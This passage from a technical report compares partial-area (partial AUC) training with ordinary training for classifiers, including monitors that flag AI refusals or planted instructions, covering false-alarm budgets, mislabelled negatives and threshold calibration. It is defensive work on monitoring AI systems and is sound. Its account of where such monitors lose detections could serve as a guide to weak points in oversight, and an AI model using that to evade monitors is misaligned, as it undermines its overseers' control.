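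A second version, aimed at the 5% budget, did worse than ordinary training. Its TPR at that budget was 57.4%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training, which amounts to about 71 fewer refusals. Some of the drop could come from a stricter threshold rather than a worse curve, but 14 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

Gao inspected the test results before trying either version and calls the experiment exploratory. One example is enough to prove that the full area and the TPR at a threshold can move in opposite directions. However, the experiment is poor evidence that partial-area training usually helps a monitor, because only one of the two attempts succeeded and both used the same dataset.

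### What it costs

The most direct drawback is the drop in full area from 0.934 to 0.918. This doesn't matter to an operator who will always stay below an FPR of 10%, but it does to one who later wants to run the same monitor at high recall as a first filter. Training on too narrow a range can also reduce performance within the range of interest. In Zhu and colleagues' Melanoma test, a method that concentrates on the top of the ranking had an average TPR of 0.744 for FPRs up to 30%, below cross-entropy's 0.765.

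Training on a partial area uses fewer cases in each update. The batches in that experiment had 64 images, so a region up to 30% contains at most 19 negatives per batch. A region up to 1% would contain fewer than one on average, and even the batches of 1,024 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments would have only nine negatives in that region.

The extra settings can matter more than the choice of method. SOPA needs a value of β for training, which Zhu and colleagues chose from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 using validation data, even when the target was 0.3. With three learning rates, that makes nine combinations, compared with three for cross-entropy. Their two-way method needs 27 combinations. Jiang and colleagues' exact method is sensitive to the starting value of the stored weights that mark which negatives are in the region. On one CIFAR-10 task, changing the starting value from 1 to 0.2 lowered the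 partial area for FPRs up to 50% by nearly 0.1. With good settings, the method beat cross-entropy on that task by 0.012.

Training on a partial area takes longer mainly with some methods, such as Narasimhan and Agarwal's support vector training and the nested loops of Yao and colleagues. Kumagai and colleagues select within the batch, and their training took 90 seconds with either objective on one dataset and 303 or 306 seconds, depending on the objective, on another.

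Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If a share π of the "negatives" are really positives, drawn at random from all positives, each has an even chance of outscoring a random positive. The full area measured on the contaminated data is then

$$(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}+\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The full area measured on contaminated data rises whenever the true area does, so the right ranking still gets the largest area. The partial area lacks this guarantee, because the hidden positives tend to score highest and so fill the region it measures.

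Kumagai and colleagues included a method that trains on the partial area and treats every unlabelled case as negative. Their results make it possible to compare it with full-area training at several levels of contamination:

| Share of "negatives" that are positive | β | Share divided by β | Datasets, out of 8, where the partial-area method won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
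| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Partial-area training loses its advantage when the share of wrong labels approaches the width of the region. For example, on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 20% hidden positives and β = 0.1, it scored 0.649, while full-area training scored 0.867.

If the same ratio matters for narrower regions, a monitor trained for an FPR of 0.1% could lose the whole benefit if one in a thousand of its harmless examples is really harmful. The protein data would have the same problem, because about one pair in 600 interacts and the 237,384 random pairs therefore probably include around 400 real interactions. These do no damage at β = 0.05, where the region contains nearly 12,000 pairs, but at β = 0.001 it contains only 237, fewer than the real interactions. In practice, labellers may mostly miss subtle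 positives, which score lower and so do less damage than positives mislabelled at random.

Methods that pick likely negatives by rank don't fully solve the problem. When Kumagai and colleagues checked an older method of this kind, the cases it picked as negatives contained more hidden positives than a random pick on seven of the eight datasets, up to 2.2 times as many. Its partial area was 0.02 to 0.13 lower than that of a method given the true labels.

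Finally, the developer may have to retrain when the budget changes. If reviewers can handle only half as many alarms as before, an ordinary model needs a stricter threshold, but a model trained for the old region may need retraining and then recalibration, because certified thresholds apply to one fixed scoring model. The result of retraining is also hard to predict. In Gao's two versions, the approach that gained three points at a 10% budget lost 14 points at 5%.

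### Benchmark bounds and real budgets

Zhu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both use FPR bounds of 0.3 and 0.5. In the German breast-screening programme, about 3.6% of women without detected cancer were false alarms, so even the 0.3 bound is about eight times that rate. Anthropic's newer monitor flags 0.05% of real traffic, and the 0.3 bound is 600 times that rate. Kumagai and colleagues' bounds of 0.1 and 0.2 are closer to the screening rate but still far above the rate for a monitor that blocks conversations.

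Partial area up to a loose FPR bound can hide what happens at a strict one. The range below 1% FPR is only a thirtieth of the range up to 30%, so a model that lost every detection at FPRs below 1% would lose at most 0.033 of its partial area up to 30%. Classifier A from the earlier examples would lose only 0.009, the same size as SOPA's gain over full-area training on CIFAR-10. A gain of 0.01 or 0.03 on these benchmarks could therefore come with a better, equal or much worse TPR at 1% FPR.

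None of these experiments used a region that ends at 1% or below. The KDD Cup range comes closest, ending at 2.02%, followed by Narasimhan and Agarwal's tests at 2% to 5%. The effect at lower false positive rates is unclear because the trend across regions is inconsistent. Kumagai and colleagues' average gain was slightly larger at β = 0.1 than at 0.2, whereas Gao found a gain at 10% but a loss at 5%. A narrower region makes full-area training a worse match for the goal, but it also leaves fewer negatives to learn from.

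Some of the test sets are too small for a strict bound. The Melanoma test set has about 3,255 negatives and 58 positives, so only 33 negatives would fall in the region below a 1% false positive rate, and the positives are by themselves too few to detect a difference of 0.03. The iNaturalist test set is large enough, with about 22,700 insects as negatives and 3,000 fungi as positives, which would put 227 negatives in the same region. Scoring the trained models again at that bound would take almost no compute.

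### Ordinary training with a better threshold

A developer can also keep ordinary training and choose a better threshold. In Gao's results, a monitor with ordinary training caught 81.3% of refusals when its threshold was set near the 10% point of the calibration data, without a safety margin. With partial-area training, the same monitor caught nearly as many, 81.1%, but its FPR was 6.7% instead of 11.4%, or 33 false alarms instead of 56. The 11.4% rate also exceeded the 10% budget. Here partial-area training improved the curve, and no choice of threshold under ordinary training could have matched the result.

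On the Models Under Pressure test, the main problem was too few calibration negatives. Adding more could raise the combined monitor's TPR by about ten points at the 5% budget without retraining. That is twice the gain partial-area training achieved on LASR at an equal FPR.

Better training data can also help more than a new objective. For example, training on harmless conversations matched to attacks sharply reduced false alarms on such conversations for a probe that looks for planted instructions. Partial-area training also concentrates on hard negatives, but it puts more weight on those already in the data instead of adding new ones.

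Training on the full area is an option between cross-entropy and partial-area training. Its gain over cross-entropy was 0.023 on CIFAR-10 and 0.017 on Melanoma, compared with 0.032 and 0.044 for SOPA. It needs no β and tolerates random labelling errors, and the same model can be used with any budget.

A developer can train an ordinary model before deciding whether to train on the partial area, because Zhu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both start from a network trained with cross-entropy. The developer can certify that model's threshold and measure its TPR at the budget. If the TPR is too low and more calibration data wouldn't raise it, the developer can continue training on the partial area, starting with a region somewhat wider than the budget. To compare the two models, the developer needs to set both thresholds by the same rule on the same calibration negatives, then measure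 TPR and FPR on test cases not used for any earlier choice.
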